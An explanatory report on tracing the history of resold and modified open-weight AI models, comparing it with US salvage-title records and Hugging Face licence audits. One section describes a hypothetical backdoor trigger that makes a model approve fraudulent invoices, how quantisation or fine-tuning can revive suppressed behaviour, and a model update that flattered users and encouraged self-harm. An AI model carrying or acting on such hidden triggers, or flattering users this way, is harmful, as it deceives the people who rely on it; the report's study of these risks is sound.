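# Resold and modified AI models: recording their history and removing hidden behaviour

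## How AI models are copied, changed and passed on

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, other people can download, run and change. Companies, researchers and hobbyists retrain, combine or compress these models, then publish or sell the results, which others modify again. A model made from another model's weights or outputs is a derivative, and the chain or graph of models behind it is its lineage. In 2025 more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models meant for many uses) were open-weight, according to *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and found that the family of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations.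 The person at the end of such a long chain often cannot tell what the earlier owners did.

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed scheme of arithmetic, and weights, which are the several billion numbers used in that arithmetic. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over a very large number of examples until the output is useful. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the adjusted weights, so anyone who copies them, along with some small files of settings and vocabulary, has the whole model and can run it without the training data or the developer's computers.

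*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) describes a model by its training data, training algorithm, architecture, weights and behaviour. A download contains the model's architecture and weights, which together determine its behaviour. The training data and algorithm, which make up the model's history, stay with the developer unless the developer publishes them.

### Five ways to make one model from another

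Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but most weights change only slightly because fine-tuners take small training steps to preserve the model's existing abilities. The new file has the same size and layout as the old one, and it does not include the earlier weights or a list of the new training examples.

Training an adapter is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. The fine-tuner freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. In a common version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the adapted model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. The adapter begins as separate files. Thinking Machines'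 manual page *tinker_cookbook.weights.build_hf_model* describes a software tool that combines a base model and an adapter folder into a complete model. Someone who has the exact base model can subtract its weights to recover the change, but to everyone else the merged model looks like any other full-sized model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, with little or no training. The models usually share an ancestor. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a paper on a computer-vision model, writes the operation as a weighted sum:

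merged model = W₀ + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + …

Here W₀ is the shared starting model, each ΔW is the change that one derivative made to it, and the shares w add up to one. The merged file stores only the sum, so a merged value of 0.385 could be the average of 0.42 and 0.35, or of 0.40 and 0.37. *Witness Overlap* (2026) describes a test for placing models in a family tree. The test put merges of two relatives on the correct side of their common root in at least 95% of trials, but it does not identify which models were merged.

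Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that the model runs more cheaply. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to roughly 4. In the simple scheme that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, set out, each weight w in a block becomes

Q(w) = d × round(w / d), with d = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

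where N is the number of bits and d is the step between storable values. The architecture stays the same and the fine differences between weights disappear for good. Nor is there one correct result. For *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), researchers quantised the same merged model with five separate code libraries and got six outputs, no two of them identical bit for bit. A file fingerprint therefore cannot tie a quantised model to its original unless the checker knows the exact tool and reruns it.

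Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights, so it can have a different size and architecture, and its weights need not resemble the teacher's. Because the method needs only outputs, it also works on models whose developers never released the weights. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation page lists four relations that a model can have to its base (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version) but does not include distillation.

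### One model, four owners

Suppose a laboratory releases a model named Heron. The table tracks Heron and one of its weights through four owners. At the final step, the largest weight in the block is 0.8, so a 4-bit version stores values in steps of 0.1.

| Owner | What the owner does | The weight | What the next party receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trains and releases Heron | 0.31 | Full weights, a licence, a long description |
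| Accounting software firm | Fine-tunes Heron on invoices | 0.42 | Full weights, a short description naming Heron |
| Hobbyist | Merges the firm's model half and half with another Heron derivative, in which the weight is 0.35 | 0.385 | Full weights, the names of two parent models |
| Hosting company | Quantises to 4 bits, renames the model and sells access | 0.4 | Answers through an interface |

The last customer is a wholesaler that uses the model to check invoices and pays the hosting company per request. Its staff can send text, read and time the answers, and look at the seller's web page, but they cannot open the weights. Unless the seller tells them, they do not learn that the model is a merge, that it runs at 4 bits or that it descends from Heron. The seller could also substitute a different model overnight under the same name. The wholesaler sees only the model's outward behaviour,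 which is one of three views that Pal and colleagues distinguish. The other two are its history and its internal composition.

The hosting company is slightly better placed, because it holds the merged weights and can compare them with other public models. It knows about the accounting firm's training data only if the firm described the data and the hobbyist repeated the description. A provenance record is a statement of where a model came from and what people did to it, with any supporting evidence. On sharing sites this is mostly the model card, a descriptive file that the publisher writes. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) points out that readers have to take the card at face value, since nothing prevents a publisher from lying in it. On Hugging Face, the uploader names the base model in one field of the card, and the site infers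 how the two models are related unless the uploader specifies it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that uploaders put quantised versions in a separate repository and use the same field to link back to the original model.

### Behaviour that comes with the weights

Suppose that an employee of the accounting firm slipped a few hundred extra examples into the fine-tuning data, labelling every invoice that contains the words "standing order 7" as "approved". The result is an implanted behaviour, meaning a behaviour that an earlier developer trained into a model, openly or secretly. It is also a backdoor, because it is hidden and appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model works as advertised on other invoices, so ordinary testing finds nothing wrong.

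The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoored behaviour appears. If the model approves 190 of 200 bad invoices that contain the phrase, the rate is 95%. If a later owner retrains the model to remove the backdoor and the rate falls to 12%, the model still has residual behaviour, meaning an implanted behaviour, or part of one, that remains after changes meant or expected to remove it. Measuring either rate requires knowing the trigger, which only the employee knows in this story. Researchers have planted backdoors in language models to test whether safety training removes them.

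Sabotage of this sort is plausible. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reporting from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. They also cite researchers who uploaded a model designed to give false information on targeted topics, and others who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens that a stranger could have used to publish models under someone else's name. These cases show that people can get the access needed for sabotage, though none involved a malicious backdoor that passed through several owners and did damage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that open-weight models more often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, and that a complex supply chain makes it easier for a single actor to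 introduce harmful behaviour.

Other unwanted behaviour reflects a policy that the developer makes little effort to hide. For example, a developer may train a model to decline questions about certain political events, and every derivative starts out with the same refusals. Owners differ on whether such refusals are a defect, just as they differ on whether they want a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

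Harmful behaviour can also get into a model by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found after the release that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it could go back to the previous version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A fault in that model would have stayed in every copy and passed into anything built on one.

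How hard it is for a buyer to find a behaviour depends on its origin. Anyone can test for political refusals by asking political questions, and accidental faults tend to show up in ordinary use. A backdoor is harder to find because whoever plants it chooses the trigger so that neither such tests nor ordinary use will reveal it.

### Suppression and removal

A behaviour that has stopped appearing may still be in the weights. It is suppressed if it can return after a further change to the model, and removed if nobody can readily bring it back.

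In a variation of this example, the hobbyist discovers the backdoor and retrains the model against it instead of merging. The accounting firm had moved one weight from 0.31 to 0.42. Retraining lowers it to 0.37, and the attack success rate drops to zero. The hosting company then quantises the model in steps of 0.1, which rounds both 0.37 and the untreated 0.42 to 0.4, so the repair is lost. If retraining had returned the weight to 0.31, it would have rounded to 0.3 and the repair would have held. At 8 bits, the step would be only 0.00625, and even the smaller repair would survive.

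Many weights contribute to a real behaviour, so the outcome depends on how many of them round back to their old values. *QUAIL* (2026) states that rounding divides the possible values into buckets one step wide, and that a change smaller than half a step has a significant chance of leaving the weight in its old bucket. If the weights are spread evenly across the buckets, that chance is 1 − (change ÷ step). For a step of 0.1, it is 50% when the change is 0.05 and 99% when the change is 0.001.

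Zhang and colleagues showed this effect in machine unlearning, which is retraining intended to make a model forget specified material, in this case BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Where the unlearning method also protected the model's general usefulness, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After 4-bit quantisation they kept 83%. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation as in the Heron example: unlearning uses very small training steps to avoid spoiling the model, and rounding wipes out the small changes that result.

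Newer unlearning methods partly prevent quantisation from restoring forgotten material. *KUDA* (2026) reports forgetting that holds at both 8 and 4 bits, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery at 4 bits. But fine-tuning can also restore the material. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned models after unlearning. One common unlearning method had cut a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and a single round of fine-tuning on that material restored it to about 77%. This is a harsh test, since part of the gain could be new learning, but fine-tuning on unrelated text also restored the material, more slowly. In models whose other abilities had collapsed along with the targeted knowledge, fine-tuning still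 brought material back, while quantisation did not.

So a behaviour is only "removed" relative to a certain amount of effort to bring it back. With enough training, anyone can teach a bad behaviour to a clean model, so a fair test compares how much training it takes to revive the behaviour with how much it takes to teach it to a model that never had it. The unlearning experiments also deal with facts and passages of text, and a backdoor could be easier or harder to remove.

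Anyone who takes over a used model needs to know its history and whether retraining reliably removes a behaviour that an earlier owner put in, or merely stops it from showing. On history, Casper and colleagues ask, "What modifications has it undergone since its original release?" One question is whether the people who change a model can record what they did in a form that later users can rely on. Technical tracing helps only in part. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares it to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful although people can get around it with some effort.

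## Salvage titles: how the United States records damage to cars

Used-car buyers face much the same problem as the wholesaler in the Heron example. A repaired wreck can look like any other car, and the seller may not mention the crash. In the United States, state motor vehicle agencies record serious damage on a car's ownership papers, and a national database links the states' records. Sellers have looked for ways around this system for decades, so its weak points are well known.

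### From a crash to a branded title

The manufacturer gives every car a vehicle identification number (VIN), which stays with the car through every sale and repair. The number appears in several places on the car, some of them hidden, so that an inspector can check one against another. A certificate of title, issued by a state, names the owner of the car with that number. Someone who buys a used car normally has to apply for a new title, which gives the state a chance to look into the car's past.

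A brand is a permanent label on the title record, such as "salvage", "flood" or "rebuilt". States write their own branding rules. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), a nonprofit association of officials, runs the national database. It translates the states' labels into more than sixty standard brands, according to its *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2024 Annual Report*.

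The process often starts when an insurer declares a car a total loss because repairing it would cost more than paying for it. The Department of Justice set out the test in the Federal Register (2009). A car is a total loss if

repair costs + lost resale value + rental costs > value before the accident − proceeds from selling the wreck

Suppose a car was worth $10,000 before a crash and would sell for $3,000 as a wreck. The insurer can pay the owner $10,000 and recover $3,000, at a net cost of $7,000. If repair and the associated costs come to $7,500, the insurer saves $500 by declaring a total loss.

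An insurer's decision to write off a car is financial, and the car may still be safe to drive. The Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles' *Salvage Study 2019 Report* (2019) lists hail damage and hard-to-find parts as possible reasons for writing off a safe car. Even minor repairs can push an old, cheap car over the threshold.

An insurer's declaration does not by itself put a brand on the title. In Virginia, the insurer or owner of a newer car must apply for a salvage certificate, which replaces the title and keeps the car off the road. Whoever repairs the car must get it through a safety inspection and a separate examination for stolen parts. The state then issues a title with a permanent "rebuilt" brand.

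### How title washing works

Suppose a repairer buys the $10,000 car at a salvage auction for $3,000 and spends another $3,000 on used parts and paint. The car might sell for $6,500 with a "rebuilt" brand, but for nearly $10,000 with a clean (unbranded) title.

Title washing means getting a car a new title without the brand. The repairer takes the branded title to a second state and applies for a new one there. The second state may have no matching brand, or it may exempt cars above a certain age, such as seven or eight years (Mays, 2014, *Storm Surge*, Cars.com). Some sellers also alter the paper title before they hand it in. If the clerk relies on that paper and the state's own rules, the new title has no brand. A buyer in a third state then receives a genuine title that doesn't mention the crash, and a clerk there who copies it correctly repeats the omission.

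For this reason, a state has to find out whether any state ever branded the car, and it cannot rely on the previous title or even on a call to the state that issued it. The Department of Justice noted in the Federal Register that without a shared database, a clerk would have to contact every state separately.

Other sellers avoid the brand in the first place. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, ABC News paid a New Jersey dealership $20,000 for a Ford pickup that had spent two days underwater. An insurer had declared the truck a total loss, but it never received a flood title. An insurance manager told Mays about repairers who had stuffed newspaper where an airbag should be and glued the cover back on. It is less clear how often a missing history leads to injury. Most participants in the Virginia study thought the main harm to buyers was lost resale value, and they knew of no specific safety problems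 that a lack of history had caused. LKQ, which buys wrecks for parts, disagreed and considered the hidden damage the greater concern.

### The national database

Congress ordered a national title database in the Anti-Car Theft Act of 1992. A 1996 amendment renamed it the National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS) and moved responsibility for it from the Department of Transportation to the Department of Justice. The consumer group Public Citizen later sued over the delay in issuing detailed rules, and a federal court ordered the Department of Justice to publish them by January 30, 2009, which it did.

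The rule, which appears in its July 2026 version in eCFR's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System (NMVTIS)* (2009), requires the following reports:

| Who reports | What they report | How often |
|---|---|---|
| States | Titles, with the VIN, brands, owner's name and mileage | Every 24 hours |
| Junk and salvage yards, including salvage auctions, that handle at least five such cars a year | The VIN, the date, who supplied the car and what became of it | Monthly |
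| Insurers | Junk, salvage and total-loss cars of the current model year and the four before it | Monthly |

The 1992 Act set the monthly reporting interval. The Department of Justice acknowledged in 2009 that monthly reporting did not match electronic business practice. It encouraged insurers and yards to report within 24 hours but had no power to require it. A car can therefore be sold before the report of its crash arrives.

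The rule also requires a state to query the database before it issues a title to someone who bought a car in another state. When the repairer of the $10,000 car applies for a title in the second state, the clerk enters the VIN. A central index identifies the state that issued the latest title, and that state's system returns the details. The database also supplies every brand that any participating state has put on the car, along with reports from insurers and yards. The clerk compares these records with the paper title and can restore a missing brand. If the second state issues a new title, the database notifies the first state, which can then deactivate its own record so that the car does not have two active titles.

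To prevent fraud, the rule forbids the operator from letting anyone delete a report of junk or salvage status, even if it is wrong. If a yard mistakenly reports a car as crushed, the owner can have state inspectors confirm the car's identity from its hidden VINs and can then file their findings with the state. This adds a correction to the car's history but leaves the mistaken entry in place.

States were slow to join. When the rule came out in 2009, 13 states participated fully, 14 regularly supplied data and 10 were taking steps to do so. The database then held about 300 million VINs and 40 million brands. The rule gave every state until January 1, 2010 to comply, but Mays found that six states and the District of Columbia were still not reporting in 2014. According to an earlier AAMVA annual report, *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System*, Oregon finished joining only with help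 from a grant programme that began in 2018.

By September 2023, 50 of the 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) were participating, and the database held 659 million current title records and 203 million brand records, according to AAMVA's *National Motor Vehicle Title Information System 2023 Annual Report*. A year later it held 680 million title records and 219 million brand records, and Hawaii was still not participating. There are far more current title records than cars in use because a record stays current until another state issues a title. In fiscal 2018, Virginia was the state of record for 17 million VINs, more than twice the number of vehicles with an active registration there.

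### How common washing is, and what the checks catch

Estimates of washed titles rely on data from companies that sell vehicle history reports, and these companies gain customers when buyers worry about hidden damage. Experian, which runs the AutoCheck service, found that in the first half of 2008 more than 185,000 vehicles lost their brand when owners retitled them in another state. These were more than 15% of the vehicles damaged in that period, according to WardsAuto's *Many Damaged Vehicles Are Sold With Clean Bill of Health* (2008). The Department of Justice cited Experian's count to support its 2009 rule.

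CarFax, another seller of history reports, estimated in 2014 that title washing could affect nearly 800,000 vehicles on American roads. Mays divided CarFax's state totals by the number of registered cars and got one washed title for every 325 cars nationally, with rates of one in 45 in Mississippi and one in 2,127 in Ohio. The article calls these shares of used cars, but registered cars include those still with their first owner.

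The two companies' figures are hard to reconcile. At the rate Experian found in 2008, sellers would have produced 800,000 washed titles in just over two years, but CarFax drew on registrations going back to 1981. Owners will have scrapped some of the older cars, and washing may have declined after 2008. The companies may also have counted different things. A brand can disappear without intent to deceive if the second state has no equivalent for it.

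The 2014 ranking of states offers some evidence that the database reduces title washing. Six of the seven jurisdictions that did not report to NMVTIS were among the 25 with the highest rates of washing; by chance, three or four would have been. They included Mississippi, which had the highest rate. But New Jersey did report and still had the second-highest rate, one car in 87. Hurricanes had flooded large numbers of cars in both states, which would have raised their rates whether or not they reported.

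States also count the missing brands they restore. In the year to September 2024, Indiana restored 55,819 and Texas 23,761, according to AAMVA. The Texas agency attributed 18,916 of its cases, or 80%, to clerks who had failed to copy a brand printed on the old title. Another 2,617 cases involved titles from other states that lacked a brand recorded in the database, which is the pattern washing would produce. Most of the benefit in Texas therefore came from correcting office errors, which would have misled later buyers just as a washed title does.

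No one knows how far NMVTIS has reduced fraud. The number of restored brands can rise because states check more carefully or because sellers cheat more often, and AAMVA does not estimate how many washed titles still get through. In 2009 several commenters asked the Department of Justice for quantitative proof that the system worked. The department cited a private study's estimate of $4 billion to $11 billion a year in potential benefits and predicted that full participation would eliminate the usual form of brand washing. It also conceded that the full benefit would be hard to measure until every state took part. Nearly every state now does, but a before-and-after comparison needs a reliable earlier estimate, and the Experian and CarFax figures disagree too much to provide one.

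The Virginia Department of Motor Vehicles obtained extracts from the database for its 2019 study, but its analysts concluded that any analysis of the data would be unreliable. A yard or other business had reported one car as crushed in December 2015 and again in August 2017, and the final outcome for many other cars was unknown.

### How damaged cars still get clean titles

NMVTIS carries brands from state to state, but each state decides which cars to brand. In 2019 the salvage rules in Kentucky, Maryland and West Virginia applied to cars of any age, while Tennessee's applied only to cars from the last ten model years that were worth at least $1,500. Virginia required a salvage certificate mainly for cars of the current model year and the five before it, and for any car worth at least $10,000 before the damage. The insurer of an older, cheaper car could usually choose a clean title even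 after declaring a total loss.

The Virginia study examined a proposal to end this exemption. LKQ supported it, saying that heavily damaged cars were going to auction with clean titles only because of their age. Other participants suspected that LKQ wanted to buy wrecks more cheaply. LKQ replied that insurers and auction companies opposed the change because cars with clean titles sell for more. The agency estimated that it would need 29 more employees if applications and examinations doubled. Most participants wanted to keep the law as it was, partly because a buyer could already find an insurer's declaration in a vehicle history report. This leaves buyers to check for themselves, and some never order a report. Even dealers had missed such declarations, and some had been sued by customers who discovered them later.

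Under a separate age limit, insurers have to report only cars from the latest five model years to NMVTIS. LKQ put the average age of cars on American roads at eleven years. A salvage yard or auction that takes in an older wreck must still report it, but if the owner keeps an older car after the insurer pays the claim, the federal rule may not require anyone to report the loss.

Some businesses also fail to make the required reports. Nate Bradley, who investigates vehicle crime for the Missouri State Highway Patrol, told AAMVA that a company in a $156 million scrap-metal theft case did not know what NMVTIS was. AAMVA's *NMVTIS Model Junk/Salvage and Insurance (total loss) Vehicle Reporting Legislation for States*, revised in September 2026, proposes that yards prove they have reported their cars before they can renew their licences. A first failure to report would be a misdemeanour and any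 later one a felony.

States differ in how they use the reports they receive. Indiana uses them to restore washed brands. Michigan adds a brand only when the customer applies for one. Ohio used to brand titles automatically based on these reports, until dealers sued because the state was doing so without the owners' knowledge. The legislature then suspended the practice until 2021. Car owners can fairly object to such branding, since an insurer's decision to write off a car doesn't necessarily mean the car is unsafe.

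Cloning also defeats the record. A thief buys a badly wrecked car that still has a clean title, steals a sound car of the same model, and puts the wreck's VIN on the stolen car. The title is genuine and the database may show no problem, but both describe the wreck. The Department of Justice noted in 2009 that a clean title could more than quadruple the criminals' profit, and that one state had broken up a ring that cloned more than 250 cars worth $8 million. Current numbers are uncertain. Indiana recorded 2,685 cloned vehicles in fiscal 2024, but its officials think most of these were typing errors. Michigan ordered just over twenty physical inspections in the same year, and about half revealed a cloned or renumbered car.

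### What the system depends on

Cloning is worthwhile for thieves because every record in the database is tied to a VIN. A clerk can connect a crash in one state with a title application in another several years later only because both records contain the same number. A car keeps its VIN and its history even after repairs that replace the engine and doors. If someone tampers with the number, inspectors can compare it with the hidden copies.

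Someone also has to be required to check the record, and for cars this is the state title office. History reports are popular, and sellers of NMVTIS data billed 26 million transactions in fiscal 2024, but buyers who have never heard of these reports still benefit when a clerk restores a missing brand. The check works because only a state agency can issue a new title. Nearly every state also has to take part. Investigators and history-report companies told the Department of Justice that sellers deliberately sought out the states that had not joined, and a clean title from one of those states could then mislead buyers anywhere.

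Finally, most of the information comes from people other than the person selling the repaired car. The insurer that paid the claim and the state that issued the earlier brand have little reason to hide the crash from the next buyer. The repairer, who has several thousand dollars at stake, does not decide what goes into the file. The system is weaker when the seller is also the source of the information. Bradley alleges that some large rental companies, which insure themselves, have sold crashed cars at salvage auctions without getting the salvage titles required by law. No outside insurer handles such a claim, so the record depends on the auction to report the car. This overlap is normal for AI models, because the main account of a model's history comes from whoever publishes it.

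## Hugging Face: how quickly declared history disappears

Hugging Face is the closest thing to a central registry for open-weight models, but uploaders can add a model without declaring its history. The site hosted 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, according to Ritch (2026) in *Spanner*.

### What uploaders can declare

Hugging Face recommends that every model come with a card covering its intended uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its test results. A block of labelled fields at the top of the card holds details that the site's software can read. If the hobbyist in the Heron example filled in this block, it might look like this:

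```
license: apache-2.0
base_model:
- accounting-firm/heron-invoices
- another-user/heron-chat
```

The site would then show both parents on the model's page. A visitor could follow the links back to Heron if the accounting firm had filled in its own base-model field.

Declaring a model's history on Hugging Face is voluntary. Model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes the base-model field as optional, unverified and often absent, and says Hugging Face once asked volunteers to propose missing entries by hand.

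Mistakes also tend to last. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, contrasts model cards with the lists of required components that come with ordinary software. If such a list is wrong, the program may not install, so somebody fixes it, but a model runs equally well with the wrong parent on its card. Of the 760,460 models Stalnaker collected in July 2024, 675 had cards that listed the model as its own parent.

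### How often the parent is missing or wrong

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) report that only 29.6% of 1,922,385 models had a base-model entry in August 2025. Some of the other 70% may have had nothing to declare, because a model trained from scratch has no parent.

Estimates of how many models lack a card conflict. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of 238 words. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the share without a card at over 60%. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found no card for at least 36% of some 800,000 models, and reached about 60% only by adding cards with no useful information about the parent, which may explain the difference. The lower estimate, about a third, therefore looks more reliable.

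Popular models can have poor model cards too. Stalnaker found an almost empty card on an OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covered only the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and still found that information on limitations and responsible use was mostly thin or missing.

A card can also be accurate but leave out the model's immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* estimated, from a manual check of 500 cards, that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent. Many named only the original model at the root of the family. If the hobbyist's card said "based on Heron", it would be true but would omit the accounting firm, where the backdoor came from.

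Stalnaker found 2,501 other entries that matched no known model and 16,477 that gave a model's name without its owner. The name "roberta-base", for example, usually means a well-known model from Facebook's researchers, but 39 other models on the site had the same name.

False entries are harder to count because someone has to compare the models' weights. Ritch did this for 101 declared parents and found two that looked unrelated to the models said to descend from them. One of those two descendants appears from its name to be half the size of its parent, and Ritch warns that removing parts of a model can make it look less related than it is. A handful of other descendants resembled a different model more closely than their declared parent. In eight cases, the uploader had listed the finished version of a Qwen model, but the weights were much closer to the base version. Ritch does not call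 any of these entries wrong, and 101 are too few to give an error rate for the whole site.

Other evidence can fill some gaps. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the text of the cards instead of the labelled fields, and found that it mentioned the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) used settings files and tags to predict how a model's maker had derived it from its parent. These predictions raised the number of chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. However, a prediction that someone fine-tuned a model does not identify the training data or the purpose.

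### An audit of two million repositories

The studies so far count gaps in individual cards. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to one kind of declaration, restrictions on use, as models pass from owner to owner. Some developers write these restrictions, such as a ban on surveillance or weapons, into their licences and expect them to apply to derivatives, but a derivative's page shows them only if its uploader states them again.

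The audit covered 2,142,823 public repositories (a repository is one model's page and files), captured in October 2025. Xu and colleagues extracted 1,033,781 links between parents and children from the labelled fields, the text of the cards and the endings of repository names, such as those that mark a quantised copy. To check the method, they had GPT-5 read 417 repositories. About 94% of the extracted links matched GPT-5's, and the method found about 94% of the links that GPT-5 found. When GPT-5 found no parent, the method still named one about 31% of the time.

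A points system then classified a licence as restrictive if it scored at least 1 point. A reference to an acceptable-use policy earned 1 point. A serious harm, such as surveillance or malware, earned at least 1.5, and a milder one, such as spam, earned 0.4. A harm counted only if it appeared near prohibiting language, so that a licence could mention privacy law without scoring. "You must not use this model for surveillance" would make a licence restrictive on its own, but a ban on only spam and harassment would not be enough, at 0.8 points.

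Xu and colleagues tested the system on 200 of the most common licence texts. GPT-5 and a human had labelled the texts separately, then resolved their nine disagreements. The system caught 81 of the 89 restrictive licences and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 111. Rare, custom-written licences could be harder to classify.

If a repository named a known licence but did not include the text, Xu and colleagues filled in the standard wording, which favoured uploaders in their audit. Jewitt and colleagues found the full text missing from 95.8% of 4,077 models labelled with common permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the notices stay attached.

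### Two measures of what survives

Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 models that had restrictions and no declared parent, and found 133,812 descendants within ten steps. Their first measure is the share of descendants that still show a restriction. It falls by half every 1.31 steps:

share remaining after h steps = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

This gives 59% after one step and 35% after two. After three steps the exponent is 3 / 1.31 = 2.29, and about 20% remain. Of 1,000 models three steps away from a restricted one, roughly 800 would show no sign of the restriction. The curve fits the data closely (R² = 0.98), but the data come from different models on a single date, not from the same chains tracked over time.

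The second measure, the auditable share, is the share of descendants whose public records are complete enough to determine which licence terms apply. A model doesn't count if its own licence or an ancestor's is missing or unrecognised, or if it merges parents with conflicting terms and the record doesn't settle the conflict.

Suppose Heron's licence bans surveillance and the accounting firm labels its version with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. This drops the restriction, so the firm's model fails the first test. It still passes the second, auditability, because both licences are on record and an auditor can see that they differ. If the firm leaves the licence field blank, its model fails both tests, and the hobbyist's merge also fails the second, whatever licence the hobbyist declares.

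The auditable share drops to 0.38 after one step, climbs above 0.5 at some points between the second and fourth steps, then falls to 0.26 at the sixth and 0.09 at the seventh. The share likely recovers because people prefer to build on well-documented models. The first step includes many poorly documented models that nobody develops further, so they drop out of later counts. Owners repairing the record probably doesn't explain the recovery, because a model's missing licence also counts against the models made from it.

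Another difference is that the first measure counts pairs of source and descendant, so a merge with several restricted ancestors can appear more than once, while the second counts each model once. This may be why 59% of restrictions survive the first step on the curve even though only 38% of models are auditable.

Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the point where the auditable share falls to 0.20 or below, and place it at seven steps. With a cut-off of 0.40, the horizon is one step. The higher cut-off better describes an ordinary user's position, because most first-generation derivatives already lack an adequate record.

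Laufer and colleagues also found that, over successive generations of models, licences drift from restrictive to permissive, and model cards become shorter and rely more on templates. Stalnaker found that the licence changed between parent and child in 24% of 274,104 pairs. In nearly a third of those cases the child had no licence, and later owners restored a dropped licence only 15.9% of the time.

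### Merged models and Python packages

A merged model can have parents with conflicting licences, which gives its maker a choice of terms. Xu and colleagues examined 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. Where the parents' terms conflicted, 6.6% of the merges (about 151 of 2,289) carried a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% (about 46 of 1,015) where every parent was restricted.

The result resembles title washing, but it is small and is not evidence of intent. The gap was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as the number of parent models. The matching made the two groups less alike in age, so changing habits on the site could explain part of the gap. In both groups, more than nine in ten merges did not switch to a permissive licence, and restrictions mostly disappear because people fail to restate them.

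To test whether this happens wherever people share code freely, Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. They started with packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep the same terms, and scored the licences of packages that depend on them from 0 (permissive) to 1 (as strict as the GPL). The average fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. It rose to 0.78 at the sixth, but only 80 packages were left.

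Xu and colleagues conclude that the steady loss on Hugging Face comes from how people reuse models, not from openness itself. The comparison with PyPI supports this only modestly. The first step on PyPI loses about as much as the first on Hugging Face. The PyPI analysis also leaves out packages with no identifiable licence, even though missing licences are the main cause of failure among models. Xu and colleagues say such packages are rare, but Jewitt and colleagues cite a study that found incomplete licensing in 13.4% of PyPI packages. Stalnaker's point about software lists is a firmer explanation, because a programmer who leaves out a required component soon finds out.

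### Would stricter rules help?

Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a platform could impose on models with missing licences. Under the first, the model inherits the strictest licence among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits a licence only if its ancestors' licences match. Under the third, every model must have a declared licence, so the platform marks a model as restrictive if it can't inherit one.

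The table gives the average horizon, in steps, when the platform applies a rule to a given share of the models with missing licences. The second rule did almost exactly as well as the first.

| Share of models covered | Inherit the strictest licence | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | more than 30 | more than 30 |

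At 75%, results vary widely around the averages. The horizon under inheritance could stay at 7 or go past 30, depending on which models the platform happened to cover.

Inheritance fails if the hobbyist uploads the merge with no licence and no declared parents, because the platform cannot find Heron's terms, however strictly it enforces the rule. It also fails when the parents are on record but none of their ancestors has a usable licence. Either gap also spoils the record of any later model that merges this one with a well-documented one. Mandatory declaration fills the gap by assigning licence terms, so it starts to help at lower levels of enforcement than inheritance does.

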